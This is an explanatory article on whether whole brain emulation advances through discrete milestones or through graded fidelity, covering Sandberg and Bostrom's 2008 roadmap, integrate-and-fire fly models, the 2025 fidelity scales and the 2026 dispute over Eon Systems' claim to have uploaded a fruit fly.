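# Whether brain emulation has discrete milestones before human-level capability

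## What a brain emulation is and how detailed it can be

A brain emulation is a computer model that produces a brain's behaviour by reproducing the processes inside the brain that cause it. In the full version, which neuroscientists call whole brain emulation and popular writers call uploading, researchers would scan the structure of a particular brain and use the scan to build software that behaves essentially as the original did. Nobody has done this for a person or a mouse. Neuroscientists are further along with smaller animals. They have complete wiring diagrams for a roundworm and a fruit fly, and run models built on them.

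Researchers disagree about whether progress from emulating animal brains to emulating the human brain is better described as a series of milestones or as a gradual increase in fidelity. A milestone is a stated achievement that a given model either has or has not reached. Fidelity is how closely a model's activity and behaviour match those of the biological brain. Part of the disagreement is about what "emulation" means and how much of a brain a model has to contain. Most of the vocabulary comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a two-day workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in May 2007.

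### Emulation and simulation

The distinction between simulation and emulation comes from computing. A program that emulates an old computer models its processor, its memory and how they handle stored bits, but not the underlying electronics. The old software then runs unchanged. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the distinction to brains, where a simulation mimics outward results and an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description.

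Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the author's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain. An emulation of that brain would either recall the memory or report that there was none.

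A footnote in the 2008 roadmap gives a formal version. At each moment the brain has a state x(t). An update rule f takes that state and the current input I to the next state, and an output rule g turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The model has a state X, an update rule F and an output rule G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it stays within a set tolerance of the original. (The footnote describes matching outputs, but its inequality, |x(t) − X(t)| < ε, compares states.) It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. Storing voltages in volts instead of millivolts, or listing the neurons in another order, would be an allowed relabelling. A model with unrelated inner workings would not be an emulation, even if its output rule corrected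 the results to match the brain's.

Applied strictly, the definition rules out emulating any chaotic system, because small differences between starting states grow, and a copy with even a tiny initial error soon exceeds the tolerance. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that whole brains do. Because brains work despite being noisy, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, in which the model's error stays below the brain's own noise level. Such a model's activity would diverge from the original brain's but remain something that brain could have produced. They say only that such a definition "may be possible", and applying it would require knowing how large the noise is.

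The definition always refers to a level of detail, meaning the smallest kind of part that the model represents. A model can reproduce the causal dynamics of neurons sending signals to each other without representing the chemistry inside them, so a claim that something is an emulation is incomplete unless it names the level. Emulation in this sense also does not require anyone to understand the brain as a whole. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a complete inventory of low-level parts, plus the local rules by which those parts change, would be enough, and that intelligence or consciousness could appear in the running model without its builders knowing how.

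Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish whether a model is an emulation from how good an emulation it is. They propose minimum requirements for a "minimal brain emulation", such as the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types and the model's ability to rewire itself. A model that exceeds these minimums is a candidate emulation, and how faithfully it matches the animal is a separate, quantitative question.

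### From a brain to a running model

Researchers first record the activity of a living animal's neurons, usually by making them glow when calcium enters the cell or by using fine electrodes. They later use the recordings to help set the model's parameters and to check the model. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with each neuron distinguishable. The closest attempts cover roughly 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the nervous system in the worm. Calcium imaging also typically takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second, which is too slow to follow individual nerve impulses in many cells.

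The next step is the scan, which destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes, which took 33 person-years for one fruit fly brain. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and how many synapses (the contact points where one neuron signals to another) each connection has. It is in effect a large, mostly empty table of numbers. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that the table doesn't include how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes, or the electrical properties of the neurons. Some of this information doesn't appear in the images at all. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom cite work on "silent" synapses, which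 lack a working receptor but look like any others under the microscope.

The modeller then chooses equations for neurons and synapses and sets their parameters. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating parameters from images the hardest and least understood step, and it remains a main obstacle. They describe one database of neurons from the cerebral cortex that recorded 135 electrical, 234 geometric and 51 genetic properties. Fitting parameters to recordings is also difficult, because different combinations of ion-channel settings can generate the same activity. In practice, researchers measure a few cells and generalise. For BAAIWorm, a 2024 worm model that Zanichelli and colleagues review, researchers checked five representative neurons against electrode measurements and assigned parameters to the others by functional group.

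Finally, the model needs a body, because what an animal does changes what it senses next. A crawling worm or a swimming lamprey constantly adjusts to signals from its own stretched muscles. Connecting a brain model to a simulated or robotic body is called embodiment. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate body, which supplies enough of the right signals for the emulation to function, from a convincing one, which feels like the original. They expect early emulations to need only an adequate one. BAAIWorm's body has 96 muscles and moves through simplified simulated water. As of its 2018 description, OpenWorm, an older and better-known project, sent signals from neurons to muscles but no sensory signals back.

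### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most models built from a connectome use the same simplified neuron. *A neural algorithm for Drosophila linear and nonlinear decision-making*, which models how flies choose between visual patterns, gives its equation in the usual form:

τ dv/dt = −v + R·I

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane, measured from its resting value, and dv/dt is the rate at which it changes. I is the current arriving from other neurons, and R, the membrane's resistance, converts that current into a voltage. The term −v is the leak, which pulls the voltage back toward rest more strongly the further it is from rest. The time constant τ is the time v takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value when there is no input. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a "spike" to the neurons downstream, and v drops at once to a reset value. The model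 treats the whole neuron as a single point with one voltage and leaves out its shape.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied this scheme to 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly, which makes it possible to see the size of the quantities involved. Every neuron rests at −52 millivolts (mV), fires at −45 and resets to −52, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. After firing it stays unresponsive for 2.2 milliseconds. When neuron j fires, then after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds the input to each neuron i it contacts jumps by

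w = (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV

and then fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The sign is positive if j excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. Work the equations through and a spike arriving by one synapse lifts the voltage by about 0.04 mV at most, so a resting neuron needs something like 160 excitatory synapses active together to fire.

The synapse numbers come from the connectome, the signs from software that predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter, and nearly everything else from earlier studies of flies. The only free parameter was the 0.275 mV, which the modellers chose so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis fire at roughly 80% of its maximum rate.

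Shiu and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits neuron shapes, gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), hormone-like signalling by neuropeptides and internal states such as hunger. All its neurons are silent until something drives them, so inhibiting a neuron that is already silent does nothing, whereas inhibiting the same neuron in a living brain might release another cell from control. The spiking equation is also less suited to the worm, because only a few of its neurons are thought to spike and many of the rest pass on smoothly graded signals.

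### Eleven levels of detail

An integrate-and-fire network leaves out much of the detail that a brain model could include. John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 workshop, proposed a scale of eleven levels of detail, and Sandberg and Bostrom adopted it with some changes. Higher numbers mean finer detail.

| Levels | Smallest parts represented | What each level adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Functional modules, brain regions | 1: information processing in the style of classic AI. 2: the connections between regions that are common to the species |
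| 3–4 | Groups of neurons, single neurons | 3: activity averaged over time. 4: individual spikes, firing properties and changing synapses |
| 5–6 | Compartments within a neuron | 5: ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages. 6: concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7–9 | Proteins | 7: protein concentrations and gene activity. 8: the states of protein complexes. 9: where in the cell those complexes sit |
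| 10–11 | Single molecules and below | 10: the random behaviour of individual molecules. 11: quantum interactions |

The fly model of Shiu and colleagues is at about level 4, although its synapses never change strength. There are biological reasons to suspect that an emulation needs more detail. Branches of a single neuron can carry out their own computations, which a point neuron cannot do, and this is a reason to use level 5. Chemicals that spread through a circuit can change which activity patterns it settles into, which is a reason to use level 6. Long-term memory requires changes in gene activity, so level 7 might also matter. But a model may not have to represent the extra detail explicitly. A simple rule that summarises the effects of the chemistry could be enough if small-scale events can be summarised without changing what happens at larger scales, a condition called scale separation.

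Computational demands favour less detailed models. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce a comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who counted how many known firing behaviours each neuron model can show and how many arithmetic operations it needs per simulated millisecond. The plain integrate-and-fire neuron shows 3 behaviours and needs 5 operations. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the ion channels themselves, shows 19 and needs 1,200, and dividing the neuron into compartments multiplies the number of operations by a further thousand to ten thousand. Izhikevich's own model shows 21 behaviours and needs 13 operations, but it does not represent the biophysics. By the definitions above, it is therefore only a simulation of the cell's electrical machinery at level 5, though it could still serve as a component of a level 4 emulation, where the spikes are what matter.

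Level 1, the coarsest level, needs comparatively little computing power, but building it would require knowledge of what each brain area computes, which nobody has. Finer levels require less of this knowledge but far more data and processing.

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought whole brain emulation would require a level of detail between levels 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, even if mature emulations could later run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought at least level 4 was needed to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything the cell's chemistry contributes. Others put the minimum for individual properties at level 5.

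The poll records the opinions of a small group of invited specialists in 2007, years before anyone had a connectome of an adult fly. They were also thinking of the human brain, so their answers don't directly show how much detail an insect emulation would need. The 2008 roadmap used levels 4 to 6 as a working assumption and left open whether deeper levels would be needed. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details are necessary among the field's central unsolved problems, and say that only experiment can settle it.

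### The animals and their neurons

Five species recur in this literature. The figures below are from Zanichelli and colleagues, except the human neuron count, which is the round number Sandberg and Bostrom use in their calculations.

| Animal | Neurons | Volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 (whole body) | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ |
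| Fruit fly, adult | 130,000–140,000 | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | 63–70 million | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human | about 100 billion | 1.2 million mm³ |

The worm count is for hermaphrodites, and males have around 80 more neurons. The fly figure covers only the brain. A male fly has about 166,000 neurons if the count includes the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Adult zebrafish have some 10 million neurons, but researchers study the larvae because they are small and transparent. The number of neurons rises by a factor of roughly 450 from worm to fly, nearly 500 from fly to mouse, and about 1,500 from mouse to human. More than half of the mouse's neurons, some 52 million, are in the cerebellum, and fewer than 9 million are in the neocortex.

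### Two meanings of "partial"

Some models are detailed but cover only part of a nervous system. Sandberg and Bostrom call them partial brain emulations, though "part-brain emulation" is a clearer name. Their examples are the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach, and the network in the lamprey's spinal cord that produces swimming. They also describe the Blue Brain Project's model of one column of mammalian cortex, with about 10,000 elaborately shaped neurons and 100 million synapses running on 8,000 processors. BAAIWorm is also a part-brain emulation. It divides each neuron into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long and gives it up to 14 kinds of ion channel, but it includes only 136 of the worm's 300 neurons.

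Other models cover nearly the whole brain but represent each neuron crudely. The leading example is the fly model of Shiu and colleagues. It meets Zanichelli and colleagues' threshold for "whole brain", which is at least 90% of the neurons in the animal's brain, excluding the nerve cord. All the modelled neurons share the same few constants. The term "partial upload", which some people use for such models, is misleading because an upload is supposed to carry over one particular animal. This model's wiring comes from a particular fly, but its electrical properties are generic, and nothing in it was fitted to that fly's activity or habits. Mineault responded that "we have not uploaded flies" when videos of virtual fly brains playing computer games spread online in September 2026.

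An emulation can be incomplete because it covers only part of the brain or because it leaves out most of what happens inside each neuron. Progress on one does not automatically bring progress on the other. A perfect emulation of a lobster ganglion would not show how a brain coordinates its regions, and adding neurons to a crude model does not make any of them more realistic. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated a network of 100 billion neurons and a quadrillion synapses, human scale by either count, on 27 processors, taking 50 days to simulate one second. The program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them. The model therefore could not include the wiring of any actual brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom judged it poorly suited to emulation.

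## The case that there are distinct milestones

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that whole brain emulation appears to have "a well-defined goal", whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. If that is right, researchers should be able to specify in advance what an emulation has to do and test whether a model does it. People who think progress has distinct milestones believe this is also true of the intermediate stages, so that a test could show whether a model of a worm or an insect had succeeded as definitely as it could for a model of a person.

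### The 2008 success criteria

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a hierarchy of criteria that runs from a list of parts to the survival of a person.

| Level | Name | What it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all the objects at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A three-dimensional scan of a whole brain at high resolution |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has a counterpart in the model |
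| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of the species' behaviour and its full capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as doing everything a certain job requires |
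| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

Levels 1a to 2 are collections of data. Sandberg and Bostrom say that these levels aren't, strictly speaking, emulations, but count them as important milestones. They are also the easiest to verify, since a scan either covers the whole brain or has gaps. The fly's connectome comes from a whole-brain scan, but it falls short of level 2, a brain database, which also needs the properties of the brain's parts. The images leave out many of those properties.

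From level 3 onward the model has to run, and each level requires something that greater accuracy at the level below would not supply. A level 4 model must learn as well as produce the right kinds of activity, which is what level 3 requires. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues can't reach level 4 however well it predicts feeding, because its synapses never change strength and tuning its constants would not change that. At level 5 the emulation has to match the scanned brain more closely than any other brain does, a test with a yes-or-no answer even if the remaining error is large. Sandberg and Bostrom say that someone who knew a particular animal should be able to recognise its emulation.

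The levels are numbered, but their criteria are vague. Level 3 requires a "substantial range" of activity and level 5 "most" memories and skills, with no figure for either, so two laboratories could agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it had passed. The criteria become precise only once someone sets the cut-offs, as Zanichelli and colleagues try to do with their "minimal brain emulation". They call the 2008 list foundational but don't expect any single benchmark to settle what counts as success.

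Sandberg and Bostrom include levels 6a to 6c because philosophers care about them, but then set them aside. They consider all three poorly understood and hard to define in measurable terms. They are also unsure how the three levels relate to one another, and whether a model that met levels 4 and 5 would automatically meet them. Level 6a is the most testable. In the limiting case, the emulation would pass a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original can't tell whether the answers come from the person or the model. But passing depends on which social role is chosen. Level 6b assumes that the same mental state can exist in different physical materials, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Level 6c depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and Sandberg and Bostrom are not sure that even a particle-for-particle copy of a brain would meet it.

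Whether an emulation is conscious and whether it is still the same person as the original sound like the most all-or-nothing questions, but nobody knows how to check the answer to either. The levels that researchers can check require someone to choose a cut-off, which is a difficulty for the milestone view.

### From test cases to a human brain

In the same roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom divide a sequence of achievements into two phases. In the first phase, researchers work on pieces of tissue, develop their methods and find out how much detail a model needs. The second phase begins when they have a mostly automated pipeline that turns a tissue sample into a simulation of that particular tissue. From then on, the main task is to scale up to larger brains.

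An early milestone is a set of ground-truth models, which are systems whose workings researchers already know, so that they can check a scan, reconstruction or simulation against the right answer. Some can be artificial. For example, the program NETMORPH grows virtual neurons with detailed shapes and connections, and researchers can cut virtual slices through the result to see whether their reconstruction software recovers the original network. This tests the tools but doesn't yet provide evidence about brains. A related milestone is to demonstrate that researchers can work out from a scan all the functional properties that matter at some level of detail. If they can't, electron microscopy alone will never be enough, and they will need another scanning method or a combination of methods.

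The next milestone is a part-brain emulation, for example of a retina, an invertebrate ganglion or a circuit in the primary visual cortex. The data must come from scanning a single brain. Success would show that emulation from scan data is feasible at all, and the piece would be small enough to compare closely with the original. Sandberg and Bostrom think the retina is especially promising because it is easy to reach, well studied and not too complex.

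The first whole animal on the list is one with a fixed set of neurons (a eutelic animal), such as the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers can match cells between individuals, but the worm's neurons are tiny and hard to record from, and in 2008 their electrical properties were largely unknown. Sandberg and Bostrom say researchers may skip this step and begin with a more complex invertebrate.

The next item on the roadmap is a snail or an insect that learns. This would test whether the method produces appropriate behaviour in an animal that adapts. Researchers could also train the animal to respond to a signal, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation still gives the trained response. Reproducing typical snail behaviour would not be enough to pass, because an untrained snail doesn't have the response. As a control, researchers could build a second emulation in the same way from an untrained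 animal. If only the first one responded, the scan must have captured a memory. This is probably the closest item on the roadmap to a clear pass or fail, although a weak or unreliable response would still leave room for argument.

A mouse or rat emulation would show that the approach can handle the anatomy of a mammal's brain. Emulating a larger mammal would show more about how well individuality, memory and skills survive the process, and would let researchers study safety concerns before anyone tried to emulate a person. The last milestone is a human emulation that can interact with others.

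The roadmap also has a box called "organism simulation", which covers an animal's neural control, its body and its interaction with an environment. Sandberg and Bostrom say it is not a true emulation because modellers build it from known data about the species and not from any individual. If modellers adjust a generic worm until it crawls properly, they have found a set of parameters that produces crawling. They haven't shown that a scan of a worm contains enough information to rebuild that worm, and they have no particular worm whose habits they could look for in the model.

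A model can mix species data with individual data. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues uses one animal's wiring but generic electrical constants, so it is neither an organism simulation nor an individual emulation. Later models may replace the generic constants with individual ones a few cell types at a time. The difference between the two kinds of data is clear enough, but a model can move from one to the other gradually.

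### The argument from scale separation

A model can be accurate without representing a system's smallest parts if the system has scale separation, meaning that its small-scale and large-scale processes happen on scales of size or time that differ by orders of magnitude and so become uncoupled. In a laser, atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field in a vast number of microscopic events, which produce a few large-scale patterns of light, called modes, that grow and decay. Physicists can simulate the modes accurately without following any of the atoms. Computers also have scale separation, which is why an emulator can track bits and ignore electric currents. Very small events in a brain sometimes have large consequences, since stimulating individual neurons can change an animal's sensory decisions, but this alone doesn't show that a model of a brain must represent its smallest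 parts.

Turbulent fluids lack scale separation. Swirls of every size affect one another, with no gap between the large motions and the small ones, so predicting the large motions requires simulating the small ones as well. Sandberg and Bostrom take the idea of scale separation from the philosopher Rafaela Hillerbrand, who examines its role in quantitative modelling more generally in a later chapter, *Explanation Via Micro-reduction* (2015).

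Whole brain emulation depends on being able to simulate the brain without tracking its finest details, as is possible for a laser but not for turbulence. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that there is at least one level of detail, somewhere between the atom and the whole brain, at which a full scan and inventory would be enough to meet the higher criteria for success. They suggest that a simple rule for how a synapse passes on signals and changes strength might replace the detailed chemistry inside it, or that chemical concentrations might replace individual molecules. They think it less likely, but possible, that small columns of cortex could replace single neurons. If nothing coarser works, simulating every atom would probably do, but it would take enormous computing power.

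If the cut-off exists, a model that leaves out something above it omits causes that matter, and its rules don't determine what the brain would do next. Better tuning can make such a model a better simulation, but it can't make it an emulation. A model that represents everything down to the cut-off omits none of those causes. On this argument, emulation is a distinct milestone because the difference between the two kinds of model is real and doesn't depend on what people call them.

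The step is weaker than it looks, because a sufficient level of detail can exist while models approach it gradually. A model may represent the right kinds of parts and still have the wrong numbers for most of them. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) gives several examples. Detailed neuron models can have thousands of compartments, and modellers merge some of them to save computing time. The error, measured against the most detailed version, grows gradually as the number of compartments falls, and there is no established rule for how many are enough. Similarly, if the simulation's time steps are too long, neurons begin to fire together when they shouldn't, and the problem fades as the steps get shorter. In a reconstruction of a fly larva's brain, manual checking suggested that the tracing had missed synapses. Linssen and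 Koene note that if synapses store memories, each missing one may remove a little of the emulation's memory.

They also argue that a real system has no unique, built-in scale, and that modellers choose one to suit what they want to predict. The cut-off may therefore depend on the purpose, and it may also differ between parts of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom accept both points, noting that an emulator might use different levels of detail in different parts of a system. A model could then reach the cut-off for the retina years before it reached the one for the centres that control hunger.

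Once a model's errors fall below the brain's own noise, further improvement may make no practical difference. If behaviour also deteriorated quickly when errors rose above that point, gradual improvement in the parts would produce a fairly sudden improvement in the whole. An experiment suggested by Sandberg and Bostrom could test whether brains behave this way. Researchers would build the same small circuit at several levels of detail, use the most detailed version as the reference, and simplify until the behaviour noticeably changed. A sharp collapse at some level would support the milestone view, while a steady decline would count against it, even if some level of detail turned out to be good enough.

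### Would a wiring diagram be enough?

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, concludes that the connectome probably isn't the sufficient level. A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that alter how neurons work. These chemicals can switch a neuron from regular firing to bursts, and activate or silence a whole circuit. In the worm, they affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs that bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations probably do so without changing the wiring. Mandelbaum thinks it would be strange if chemistry could change the basic function of every neuron without affecting the mind.

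He offers defenders of emulation two ways to respond. They can adopt what he calls subneural functionalism, the view that the properties that matter lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below it. Emulation would remain possible in principle but would require far more data, and if it required copying the brain molecule for molecule, he thinks the project would be unworkable for the foreseeable future. Or they can accept the biological theory of consciousness, on which only the right biological material produces experience, but then no software would meet criterion 6b.

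None of this is evidence against milestones as such. If Mandelbaum is right about the wiring, there is still a cut-off, but at a finer level of detail than some people hoped. His case against the 2008 programme is also weaker than his case against relying on connectomes. He takes the "clear metric" of progress to be the distance from a complete wiring diagram, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom planned for levels of detail well beyond wiring, up to neurotransmitter concentrations. His evidence shows that wiring alone is not enough, but a model that included those concentrations could capture many of the chemical effects he describes without tracking single molecules.

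### The strict use of "upload"

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon had connected the model of Shiu and colleagues to an existing simulated body that could already walk. Neuroscientists objected strongly, and two of the published replies rest on the idea that uploading is all-or-nothing.

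*No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on Substack, compares a weather simulation with an emulator of the Nintendo 64 games console. The simulation can be useful for predicting next week's temperature, but it breaks down further ahead because its approximations are coarser than the processes in the real atmosphere. The emulator runs a game on a laptop as the original machine did, even in situations its programmers never tried. According to the essay, the main attraction of emulation is that people can trust a model's behaviour in new situations without having checked each one, provided the model has the right causes down to the necessary level.

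*No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that an uploaded fly should be able to do everything the original fly could do, for as long as the program runs, and should respond to unfamiliar events as that fly would have. Neuroscientists should also be able to experiment on it and expect the results to hold for real flies. Andregg told The Verge, "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept", and spoke of different levels. The essay responds that if Eon's fly is a partial upload, then so was the model by Shiu and colleagues that Eon built on, along with every other model that uses anatomical wiring data, which would make the term too broad to be useful. It adds that nobody calls a rough sketch inspired by a photograph a partial upload of the photograph.

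The console comparison describes well what people want from an emulation, but it doesn't show that this is possible. Engineers design computers so that small variations in voltage don't affect the bits. Nobody designed brains that way, and it is disputed whether they have a comparable separation between physical detail and computation. Even for computers, the right level of detail depends on the task. Sandberg and Bostrom note that reproducing the result of a calculation may not require simulating all of the original machine's steps, while reproducing an analogue video effect may require a detailed model of the electronics. The photograph comparison also allows some loss of detail, since in ordinary speech a photograph saved at a lower resolution is still the same photograph.

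*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the other reply, comes from Carboncopies, a foundation that campaigns for rigorous testing of brain emulations. It defines emulation much as Sandberg and Bostrom do, and stresses that what a model has to reproduce depends on its goal. An emulator of the Commodore 64 home computer has to match the original's instructions and timing closely enough to run its software unmodified, while a brain emulation meant for uploading has to match thoughts and memories that may never show in outward behaviour. The right test of the fly model is therefore whether its neurons fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as those in a living fly, rather than whether it reaches the food, which a simple program could do.

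Carboncopies asks three questions about a supposed upload. Does it have the same internal compass activity as a biological fly? Does it switch between internal states in the same way? Does it carry the memories or synaptic strengths of one individual? If not, the foundation says, it is a generic model and calling it an upload misleads the public.

These questions fit the 2008 criteria fairly well, with the one about memories belonging at level 5. But a model could pass the compass question and fail the memory one, and Carboncopies describes closer matching as earning a higher "emulation score". It also admits that there is no consensus yet on a full list of criteria. Linssen and Koene, whose examples of gradual error appear above, also work at the foundation, and they define fidelity as a matter of degree. The two positions are compatible if "upload" applies only to models near the top of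 a graded scale, which seems to be how the critics use the word. That usage is a sensible way to prevent exaggeration, and it gives the field one strict milestone for each species, but it doesn't establish that there are natural breaks on the way there.

### Gradual progress in the tools

Gradual progress can produce a clear-cut result. Sandberg and Bostrom list more than a dozen milestones, but they also say that the field has no "obvious technology thresholds". No one technology has to be finished before the others can advance. Better microscopes make image-processing software more useful, and better software makes it worth building faster microscopes. The same holds for neuron models and the computers that run them. But slow progress in one area can hold back the others by reducing demand and funding for their results.

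The automated pipeline shows how gradual progress can still produce a milestone. Each stage can improve a little every year, but the pipeline produces nothing usable until its worst stage is good enough. Its first emulation could therefore arrive suddenly after decades of small improvements. A list of completed emulations would show nothing and then a jump, even though microscope speeds and tracing errors had improved steadily throughout.

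### Insects as an intermediate goal

Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, proposes an insect brain as the milestone to aim for. His scientific reason is that insects do a surprising amount with small brains. Fruit flies combine several senses and make decisions that go beyond fixed instinct, and honeybees can count, remember things for months and tell each other where food is by dancing. A working insect emulation would also demonstrate that whole brain emulation is possible, and Collins thinks funders would then stop regarding the human version as too radical to support. A definite achievement would do more to persuade them than a slowly rising score.

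His target includes neurons divided into compartments with realistic electrical properties, synapses that change strength, chemical signalling, the effects of glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), and approximate models of the muscles, senses and hormones. He doesn't think it needs to track individual molecules. In 2018 he estimated that such an insect was 25 to 50 years away, and he soon shortened the estimate to 20.

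Collins also estimates the computing power needed by multiplying 135,000 fly neurons by an assumed 1,000 synapses each and 10 signals a second, which gives about a billion operations a second. He then multiplies by 1.2 million, the number of operations per second that one Hodgkin–Huxley neuron needs, to get 1.2 × 10¹⁵. His figure for the honeybee is ten times higher. The second multiplication counts a whole neuron's computation for every incoming signal, which is equivalent to giving each neuron 10,000 compartments. That number is high, so the estimate is more likely too large than too small. Even so, the fastest supercomputers of 2018 had enough computing power for both insects, and lack of data is a much bigger obstacle.

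In a later article, *Model Organisms for Whole-Brain Emulation*, Collins places insects in a longer series that runs from the roundworm through the fly, the bee and the larval zebrafish to the mouse and possibly monkeys. He calls these animals stepping stones and expects a reasonably straightforward, though perhaps not completely linear, progression. He finds the results of Shiu and colleagues encouraging, but he doubts that integrate-and-fire neurons alone will be enough for an emulation and still recommends modeling neurons with compartments.

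One change in Collins's series has more to do with method than with size. Researchers can hope to record from every neuron of a living zebrafish larva because it is transparent. Collins thinks they are unlikely to do this soon in a mouse, whose brain is too thick. He suggests using the Etruscan shrew for the transition. Its brain is about a sixth the size of a mouse's, and its cortex is at most slightly over half a millimetre thick, which is thin enough to image through its full depth. For the parts underneath, modellers would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and from incomplete recordings. They would need to make the same kind of inference for every larger brain.

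## The case that fidelity comes by degrees

Collins's stepping stones leave open when a model of any one animal would be finished. People who think fidelity comes by degrees believe that a model can come closer to the animal in many separate respects, and that no single improvement turns it into an emulation.

Michael Andregg puts this view briefly in The Verge's article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), where he says that uploading isn't binary. He accepts that Eon's fly is not a perfect replica and that nobody knows how much of the biology an upload has to capture. He also compares the fly to a "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the most basic version of a product worth releasing. An adviser who helped to found Eon calls the fly a "partial upload" and says it isn't a full one. Even a sceptic, the Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland, told The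 Verge that Eon had at best uploaded some of the fly's mind, and thereby some of the fly.

The original announcement, Andregg's *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), was less careful. It called the model "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Anyone who says that fidelity comes by degrees needs a scale to measure it on, but Andregg didn't say what the 91% was a percentage of. Eon Systems didn't say either in its technical description two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). In that description, Eon said it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads, and expected to share it in the "medium-term future".

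### Seven scales for the model and four for its behaviour

Zanichelli and colleagues had already published a detailed set of scales in 2025. Seven of them describe how a model is built, each with four steps, numbered here from 0 to 3.

| Property | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Simple statistical rules | Complex statistical rules or part of a connectome | Complete, verified connectome |
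| Share of neurons | Small circuit, much less than one brain area | One whole area, or several that interact | Roughly the whole brain | Roughly the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Basic types, such as excitatory and inhibitory | Some subclasses | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity (how connections change) | None | Limited, such as short-term changes | More extensive, such as changes that depend on spike timing | Full, including growth and loss of connections |
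| Neuron model | Unspecified | Units that don't spike | Point neurons, such as integrate-and-fire | Neurons divided into compartments |
| Neuromodulation (chemicals that alter how neurons respond) | None | One chemical system | Several systems | Several systems with feedback between them |
| Timing | None, or only "before" and "after" | Hundreds of milliseconds or slower | Fast enough for spikes | Microseconds or faster |

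The other four scales describe what the model does. One runs from no behaviour through simple responses to complex behaviour. Another measures how much of an individual's personality appears. A third covers whether the model behaves properly only in the kinds of situation its builders used to develop it, or also in new ones. The last measures the period over which the model can learn: seconds, days or years. The personality scale is the least precise. It places "scattered traits" between "basic traits" and a "complete profile", but provides no way to count traits.

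Zanichelli and colleagues also rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and on some dimensions every model scored 0.

The construction scales run from "pure simulation" to "full emulation", although the same report says it draws a sharp distinction between the two. Both can be true because the 2008 definition requires a model to follow the brain's own update rule, which researchers can only estimate from measurements. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to decide how close the estimate must be.

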